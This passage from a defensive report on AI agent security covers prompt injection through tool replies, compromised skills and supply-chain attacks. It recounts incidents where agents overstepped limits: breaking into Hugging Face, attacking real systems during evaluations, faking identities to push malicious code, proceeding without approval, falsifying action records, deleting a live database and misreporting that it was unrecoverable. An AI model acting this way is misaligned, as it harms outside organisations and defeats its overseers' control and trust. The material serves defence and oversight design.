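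Revoking the tokens after 12 days ended the attackers' access through Drift, but any password they found in the stolen records still worked until its owner changed it. As of CyberScoop's August report, Google had seen no further use of the stolen credentials.

### The procurement scenario

In the six agencies' purchasing scenario, an attacker who compromises a minor tool gains power over contracts and payments. The agencies do not say what the tool does, but it could, for example, convert prices from euros to dollars, which requires no access to money or contracts.

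If the converter runs on the same machine as the agent, its code may be able to read the agent's stored credentials and use them directly. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes this point about skills, which can act through any account the agent is logged in to. If the converter runs elsewhere, the attacker can still add text to its reply. For example, the reply could give the requested exchange rate and then an instruction to update a supplier's bank details, which the agent may treat as part of its work.

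Suppose the attacker changes the bank account in the contract with the seal supplier and waits for the next genuine invoice. The agent compares the invoice with the contract, finds that they match and approves the payment. An accounts department would normally also compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, but all three would match because the goods were real and only the account number was false.

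The utility can block this attack at several points. It can run the converter separately, without any credentials, and have a fixed program accept only a number within a plausible range from it. This removes the injected sentence before the model sees it. The utility can also give the agent read-only access to contracts, which is all it needs to check prices. Finally, it can set the payment system to block payments to a new bank account until a member of staff has confirmed the account by calling the supplier on a number already on file. This check would work even if the attacker controlled the agent completely.

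A spending limit on each order does not cap total spending or prevent overpayment. With a limit of 500 dollars per order, an agent can place 40 orders of 490 dollars in an afternoon and spend 19,600 dollars. A daily limit would stop this, but it would not stop the agent from paying an inflated contract price. If someone raises the price of a seal from 12 to 19 dollars, an order of 25 seals costs 475 dollars and still passes. A utility that buys 2,000 seals a year in orders of this size would overpay by 14,000 dollars without exceeding the limit. It therefore also needs to compare prices with a record that the agent cannot edit.

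### Purchasing agents in practice

Automated purchasing has worked when the task was narrow. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, saving an average of 1.5%. Walmart's buyers had decided in advance which terms the chatbot could trade and within what limits. The chatbot predated today's LLM agents, and suppliers could not persuade it to accept terms outside those limits.

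In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who argued for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop lost money. Newer models did better in a second trial, and Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer.

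Microsoft researchers reported in November 2025 that buying agents in a simulated market strongly preferred the first offer they received, which gave quick sellers an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones with better offers. Some models also sent their payments to malicious sellers that used prompt injection. These models are now old, and neither a shop in an office nor a simulation can show how often a company's ordering agent makes mistakes today. But both suggest that a purchasing agent can waste money while staying within its budget, so an operator should review what it bought and from whom, as well as how much it spent.

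More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and pass on tasks. Lotfi and Karim object that an agent lists its own abilities on a card that nobody verifies, and that the standard leaves most security controls optional. When one agent passes a task to a second and the second passes it to a third, the third can identify only the second. A supplier's agent may therefore receive a valid order without being able to tell which company authorised it.

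### A procedure for buyers

A buyer should start with a list of approved components that records each one's publisher, exact version and where it runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend restricting agents to such a list and checking regularly that the listed versions are still secure. The buyer should confirm each publisher through the supplier's own website, since the registry's page may belong to an impostor.

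Pinning a tool to an approved version works only if the software enforces it. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw in four widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agents requested the approved version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it. The buyer can instead record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved files and have a separate program check the installed files against it before each start.

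A buyer cannot lock the version of a tool that runs on the publisher's machines. The buyer can only record the tool's description and typical replies, watch for changes, and use the contract to require notice of updates. Insisting on a copy that runs on the buyer's own machines is safer for a tool that handles payments or contracts.

The contract should also specify who is responsible for securing each part, because suppliers disagree. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that Ox Security found a way to run arbitrary commands on servers through Anthropic's official MCP software. Anthropic did not consider this a vulnerability, because the user must approve the change that makes it possible. It said that developers who build on the software are responsible for securing their code. Ox replied that tens of thousands of developers cannot be expected to find and fix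 the same weakness. A buyer can ask its supplier for a written commitment to deal with the problem.

Several further contract terms follow from the cases above, and laws may require some of them anyway. The supplier should disclose any AI feature in its product, including any added later, and name the outside companies whose models the feature uses. The buyer should be able to switch the feature off and keep the rest of the product. Otherwise a utility that distrusts a new assistant in its pump-monitoring software would have to stop using the software altogether.

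A supplier should notify a customer as soon as it suspects that someone has taken the customer's credentials. Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August, 11 days after the thefts began, and its early account of who was affected was incomplete. A contract could require the supplier to name every connection it holds for the customer, so that the customer can revoke them all before the investigation ends. The customer should practise revoking them, since it may discover that nobody knows where to switch off a connection that a former employee set up.

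The buyer has to repeat checks after each update. They can compare the new files and tool descriptions with the approved ones, then run the component on an isolated machine with fake credentials and watch where it sends data, as Liu and colleagues did. This test can miss code that runs only in particular situations. For example, if the test machine had already been running Paperclip, the agent would have had no reason to open the harmful setup guide.

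### What a bill of materials can and cannot show

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to consult US guidance on SBOMs when they buy agents. Lotfi and Karim argue that the list must also cover models, prompts and any tools the agent discovers while running. People often call this extended list an AI bill of materials.

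| Component | What the list can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and supplier | Whether it will follow an instruction hidden in an invoice |
| Skill | Publisher and fingerprint of the files | What a web address in its instructions will deliver tomorrow |
| Tool on the buyer's machine | Package name and version | Whether it also sends data to someone else |
| Tool on the publisher's machine | Publisher and web address | Which code is running there today |
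| Vendor's AI product | Supplier, models and connected accounts | How well the vendor protects the tokens |

An accurate list would have included "postmark-mcp, version 1.0.16" but would not have shown that the package was copying emails. The list would have become useful on the day of Koi's report, when a company could have used it to find the affected machines in minutes instead of searching every developer's computer while the emails were still going out.

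## Agents that exceed or misread their task without an attacker

An agent can damage other organisations' systems even when no attacker has stolen a credential, altered a tool or planted a false instruction, as attackers did in the supply-chain cases. OpenAI now says that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, must cover severe cyber harm both from malicious users and from unauthorised action by the model itself.

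Such harm has three main causes, any of which could affect the seal-ordering agent. The first is a wrong or ambiguous scope. Suppose the utility tells the agent it is working on a test copy of the purchasing system but connects it to the real one, and the agent orders 5,000 seals to test whether large orders go through. The second is pursuing a goal by unauthorised means. If the 500-dollar limit blocks an order, the agent might find an employee's password in a shared file and place the order under that employee's name. The third is making a destructive error with valid credentials. The agent might delete the whole stock table, which it has permission to edit, to remove one duplicate entry.

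These causes need different remedies. A correct description of the system would have prevented the order for 5,000 seals, but it would not have kept the agent away from the colleague's password. In the real cases of 2025 and 2026, the causes often overlap, which is one reason people still argue about who or what was at fault.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to develop a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

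According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. It also left out the products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions. The main remaining safeguard was an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet.

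The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and some falsified parts of the record of their actions. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, taken production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

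Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research (both organisations study risks from AI) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

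The prompt told each agent to use one particular vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another approach, so vague instructions do not explain the attack. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours, over 90% joined in anyway, although at least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

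A better explanation is that many agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

OpenAI had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour during training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model.

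The two reports disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce their flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by forbidden means. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI did not run.

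The investigators' account of the agents' motives is less certain than their estimate of the message board's size. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alarm to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought down a shared server. OpenAI investigated, fixed the weaknesses it found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were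 on the internet again the next day.

Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems on 13 July by cutting the agents off, and disclosed the intrusion three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about their activity on its internal servers.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) identifies six runs in which Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

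In these incidents, Claude had to find a flag on another machine in a fictional setting. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. But Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. Claude got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, without having to break out of the test environment.

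Anthropic ran the tests without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, but the models had received their usual safety training. Each incident involved a different model.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
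| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious package on PyPI | Reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 published the package because it had found setup instructions that required a fictional company's developers to install a package that did not exist. It expected the company's machines to install whatever was published under that name. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it in that time.

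One of the 15 was a scanner run by a security company that Claude had not chosen as a target. The scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. When it installed this one, the package stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until late July. It was at first able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An operator that reads its agents' logs only after a scandal at another company can therefore take several months to contain an incident.

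### The UK AI Security Institute's live tests

The *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

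| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs would be a rate of 21% for Mythos 5, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one agent. It left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's misconduct can therefore make misconduct by later agents more likely, even if the operator starts each agent with an empty memory.

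In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on a person being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

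The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour, about three days after the first harmful action.

What the agents understood about their limits is less clear than in the Hugging Face case. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, and that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. OpenAI replies that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were not. Both statements can be true, because a list of networks to attack does not specify whether an agent may write to a stranger on GitHub for help with the attack.

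In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without leaving its scope. The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real. Still, a human tester with the same instructions would hardly have taken them as permission to deceive a volunteer maintainer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a response in which Anthropic calls for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely.

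### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later ran a test entirely in simulation, so no real maintainer could be harmed. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in this test more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

By contrast, OpenAI states in Astra's system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI adds in a separate safety summary that Astra is less likely than Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or take more access than it needs.

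Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering results from outside testers, although the system card includes them. In those tests, Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Operators that rely on approval requests therefore can't assume that an agent will wait for approval before acting.

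The results are compatible because most internal coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's test gave it both a reason and an opportunity. A model can become more careful in ordinary work and more likely to attack outsiders when an attack would help it complete a hard task.

### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5 was involved in both. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions into real systems, but the gap is so large that the figures must also depend heavily on how each tester set up the runs.

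The testers in all of these cases wanted to know how dangerous a model could be. They told agents to attack computers, sometimes gave them impossible tasks and removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. These conditions differ from those of an agent that orders seals, which does not spend days looking for a way into a locked machine. Multiplying a company's daily orders by 8.2%, or by one in 23,500, therefore would not usefully forecast how often its agent will exceed its task.

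OpenAI has tried to measure the effect of the missing safeguards. When it repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its products use, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These experiments are preliminary, OpenAI ran them on its own products after the event, and customers have to opt in to the reviewing model. The results suggest that ordinary deployment is much safer than the tests, but they do not establish how safe it is.

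Incident reports cannot supply the missing rate either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, but nobody knows how many runs passed without incident. Even a very low rate matters at a large enough scale. An agent that handles 2,000 orders a day and exceeds its authority once in 100,000 orders (an invented figure) will do so about every seven weeks.

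### Deleting data with valid credentials

The agents in these tests acted on systems outside their task, but an agent can also do serious damage inside a system that its operator gave it permission to change. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his approval. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

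Lemkin posted his exchanges with the agent as they happened. The agent wrote that it had ignored the freeze, and then that he could not restore the data. The second statement was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the database with Replit's ordinary rollback function. If he had accepted that claim, he might have lost the data.

The instruction to change nothing was clear, but it existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent's credential still allowed it to delete the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only a test copy.

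The facts are harder to establish in a case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system in December 2025. The agent reportedly judged it best to delete and recreate the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed.

Amazon disputed the conclusion in a public reply. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. According to Amazon, the interruption affected only a tool for examining cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production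 systems.

### Whether the model or the permissions were at fault

Amazon blames the permissions. Anthropic similarly describes its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Both companies sell the AI products involved, so they have an interest in this explanation, though it may still be correct. OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned, meaning they did not behave as it intended, but describes the circumstances as rare and unexpected.

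One way to judge these claims is to ask whether a different agent with the same permissions would have acted the same way. Anthropic's internal model and Opus 4.7 had the same unintended internet access, but the internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 continued. In AISI's tests, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action. These comparisons count against the claim that any agent would have done the same, although they are not controlled experiments. Anthropic's models faced different scenarios, and AISI has not reported how many runs each of the five models had.

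Narrower permissions would have prevented some of this harm. Opus 4.7 could not have attacked a real company from a machine that was truly offline, and Replit's agent could not have deleted a live database that its credential did not give it access to. Amazon is right that a careless engineer or a faulty script could have used the same excessive rights, but this does not show that the harm was equally likely without an AI agent. Many engineers would have hesitated before deleting a running system to fix it.

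Bad permissions explain the Hugging Face attack less well, because nobody had granted the agents access to Hugging Face and they exploited previously unknown flaws to get there. OpenAI still made mistakes with permissions. It gave many agents the same credential for a shared server, where they could exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI concludes that organisations need several independent controls, since a capable agent may defeat any one of them.

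Even an agent without malice can take credentials it has no right to use, and the company that owns them still has to replace them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive says he strongly believes there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

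For most operators, an agent's permissions are a better place to start than its model. A company that buys an agent cannot retrain the model, and the supplier may soon replace it with one that behaves differently. But the company can immediately revoke the agent's permission to delete a live database, then confirm that an attempt to delete it with the agent's credential fails.

But an operator cannot remove a permission that the task requires. A purchasing agent must be able to buy things, and it can order the wrong seals within any spending limit. An agent that repairs live systems sometimes has to restart or replace them. The operator depends partly on the model's judgement to use these permissions well. The operator therefore has good reason to prefer a model that stops when something looks wrong, and to ask the supplier for results from tests in which the intended route to the goal was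 blocked.

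## Deciding what an agent may do and enforcing the limits

An operator cannot remove a permission that the task requires, so it has to decide whether the agent may take each action automatically, only with approval, or not at all. Systems outside the model must enforce these decisions, because an agent may ignore or misread a rule that exists only in its prompt.

### Classifying actions

The operator first lists everything the agent's credentials allow, then rates each action by how much damage a mistake would do, how likely a mistake is and whether staff could undo it. The ratings must also reflect the target, since the same command may restart a laptop or a pump controller.

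Likelihood is the hardest to rate. Tests can show how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who plants instructions in text the agent reads can cause a mistake that almost never happens by accident. If the agent reads text from outsiders, the operator should assume that someone will eventually get it to attempt every action it can take. The operator should therefore not skip approval for an action with severe effects just because an error is unlikely.

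The operator should forbid any action that the task does not need, even a fairly harmless one. If a necessary action would have severe effects or be hard to undo, a person should approve it each time. The agent can take the remaining actions automatically, within limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, recommends a similar division instead of one rule for a whole session. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

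Staff may disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an LLM play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, and label the same 125 actions of a coding agent in each role. The cautious reviewer rated 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. An LLM playing a role is only a stand-in for a real reviewer, but people are likely to have similar disagreements. These are easier to settle if the ratings describe effects, such as "customers cannot pay their bills for an hour", instead of using labels such as "high-risk".

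### A permission table for a patching agent

Suppose the water utility wants an agent to install security patches on 400 staff laptops and a billing server. The ratings and limits in this table are invented.

| Action | Damage from a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Decision | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read which patches each device lacks | Medium, if the list leaks | Low | Not after a leak | Automatic | Read-only credential; no way to send data outside the utility |
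| Download a patch | Low | Medium | Yes | Automatic | Only files with the vendor's valid signature |
| Install a patch on five test laptops | Low | Medium | Yes, from a saved copy | Automatic | Only devices in the test group |
| Install a tested patch on staff laptops | Medium | Low | Yes, with hours of work | Automatic | 20 laptops an hour |
| Install a patch on the billing server | High | Medium | Only partly | Approval each time | Credential for one server and one patch, valid for 30 minutes |
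| Delete firewall logs | High | Low, unless someone requests it | No | Forbidden | Separate log server that rejects the agent's deletions |

In the six agencies' patching scenario, the agent deletes firewall logs at an insider's request because its permissions allow it. With the limits in the table, the agent might still try, but the log server would reject the request. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The table is stricter and does not let the agent delete logs at all, because patching never requires it and an administrator with a good reason to delete logs can do so without the agent.

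A permitted action can include a forbidden one. A patch is a program that usually runs with full rights over the device, so a malicious patch could delete any logs stored there. The rule against deleting logs therefore also depends on the signature check and on each device copying its logs to the separate server as it writes them.

The limit of 20 laptops an hour gives staff time to react to a bad patch, though it does not make one less likely. If staff take three hours to notice that laptops are failing to restart, the agent will have affected at most 60 of the 400.

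### Enforcing the decisions outside the model

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules for four coding agents with a program that blocks destructive operations. The program refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent, running on a DeepSeek model, attempted a forbidden purge seven times and reported that the program had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. With a neutral file in place of the rules and no blocking program, agents did something forbidden in only 4 of 60 runs. The program's refusals, however, did not depend on the agents behaving well.

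An agent that is refused an action may also look for another way to get the same result. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents do this by design. If the log server refuses to delete logs, the patching agent might try to shorten the server's log retention period so that the logs are deleted anyway. The operator therefore has to block every action the agent's credentials allow that would produce the forbidden result.

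Several mechanisms together set and enforce the limits on what an agent may do. The first is a distinct identity for each agent, with its own cryptographic key. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key not on it. If two agents share a credential, the operator cannot tell their actions apart or withdraw one agent's access without disabling the other.

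The agencies also recommend separate roles for reading and acting, which they call "Reader" and "Actuator". In the utility's case, the reader would read vendors' security bulletins and staff messages but have no permission to change anything. It would pass only a device name, a patch number and a time to the actuator, which would never see the original text. An instruction hidden in a bulletin, such as one to delete files, therefore could not reach the actuator. It could still cause the reader to name the wrong patch, so a fixed program should compare the values with a list of devices and approved patches before the actuator gets them.

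For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them. In the table, the system issues the credential for the billing server only after a staff member approves the installation. An agent that asks for permission and continues without an answer, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in tests, would therefore lack the credential it needs to install the patch. The approval must apply to one specific patch and server, or the agent could obtain it for a harmless installation and use it for another.

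A central system should also recheck the agent's permission at every call. The agent in the agencies' customer-support scenario relied on checks made at start-up, which let an attacker use account functions that should have needed fresh permission. Repeated checks also matter when there is no attacker. If an employee leaves the IT team at noon, a patch they requested that morning should not go ahead in the afternoon on their authority.

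If an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the permission it delegates should expire, and the system should record who granted it. The agencies would also forbid agents to change their own privileges. Lotfi and Karim point out that the necessary standards already exist. One lets a token carry a signed record of the delegation chain, another restricts a token to a named service, and a third ties a token to a key that only its rightful holder has, so a stolen token won't work without the key. Agent protocols leave these features optional, so an operator has to require them and confirm that the receiving service rejects tokens without them.

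*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks could increase the number of tasks an agent completed. The checks were short programs that examined the agent's requests and the state of the database before each action. An early error can silently corrupt the data that later steps depend on, and a check that blocks the error gives the agent a chance to correct it.

### An access-control system at Microsoft

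*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines many of these mechanisms. All the listed authors work at Microsoft, and the system uses Microsoft's identity products. The "critical infrastructure" in the title is the network that connects a major cloud provider's data centres. A failure in that network could disrupt services for millions of people, but the agents do not control pumps or breakers, and the results do not cover the safety of a physical process.

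Each request carries a compound identity, made up of a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity and the circumstances, such as the incident that started the work. The agent may do only what all three permit:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{context}}$$

This would stop the insider in the patching scenario, because the insider has no right to delete firewall logs and an agent acting for the insider would not have it either. It would not help if an administrator with that right started the agent and the agent then read a malicious document containing an instruction to delete the logs. In that case, only the limits on the agent or the context could prevent the deletion.

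The system then checks five layers of permission, and any layer can refuse a request.

| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the requester may use the system at all | Membership of a security group |
| Tool | Which services the agent may use | The network map, but not the service that reaches devices |
| Function | Which operations it may run there | Reading a device's details, but not changing its settings |
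| Parameter | Which values it may supply | No environment with a name that starts with "prod-" |
| Context | When and how widely it may act | Only during an active incident, on at most 10 devices |

The team that runs each tool writes the rules for it in a file, and another person reviews every change. After Microsoft switched from central control to this arrangement, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. The quality of the rules depends on how much the teams know about security, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. For example, a rule that identifies production environments by "prod-" in their names would miss one named "live-eu".

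Riskier actions require more authority. Agents can read and diagnose under their standing permissions. Configuration changes need elevated rights that last at most eight hours. Agents can make these changes only through a playbook, which is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Several people must approve a change to production, and agents cannot start the approval process.

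Malik and colleagues report that more than 20 agents made no unauthorised writes in eight months. For the network's core systems and devices, this is largely because agents have no permission to write to them. Agents can write to some monitoring and corporate development systems, but Malik and colleagues do not give separate figures for those, or count authorised changes that were wrong. For example, if an agent misdiagnosed a fault and started a permitted playbook on a healthy device, the change would not be an unauthorised write.

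The other security figures also need careful interpretation. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all, but others might have succeeded undetected. The abstract refers to thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks, but the results table lists 450 a day for the agents. Playbooks ran 1,474 times in the measurement period, or about six times a day if the period was the full eight months. They would account for the difference only if each run included hundreds of operations.

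The data are better evidence that such a system is practical. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and the system wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations. Malik and colleagues also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permissions because they hallucinated abilities. The person who delegates a task must stay logged in, which makes it difficult to use agents for incidents at night.

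### How human approval fails

Many of these designs rely on a person to approve the most dangerous actions. The largest test of such approval comes from Anthropic, which sells an automatic alternative. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

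The testers knew the code was not their own, so they may have been less careful than engineers whose own systems were at risk. But the results are consistent with fatigue in ordinary use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are probably harmless. The 39% rejection rate for plans Claude presents for approval is more telling. A plan describes the agent's goal, so it may be easier to judge than a single command.

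Approval requests often give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" doesn't show what the script contains.

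People did better in an experiment that described actions in plain language and asked about only 18. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The tasks and participants were too different from Anthropic's for a direct comparison, but one would expect fewer and clearer requests to produce a higher rate.

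Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that had to decide on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. An operator that puts most of an agent's actions in the "approval" column can expect a similar problem, so the utility's table requires approval for only one of six actions.

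Turan shows with a simulation how extra requests can reduce safety. It assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first $C$ requests and then gets worse, so that the chance of a correct decision on request number $\ell$ is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

If $C$ is 25, the reviewer is right 60% of the time on the 45th request and 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. When the system sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% that looked riskiest. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions, this worked 40% of the time against a system that sent most of them for review.

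These results come from the assumption about fatigue, not from measurements of real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, but their reliability started at 17%, far below the 100% that Turan assumes.

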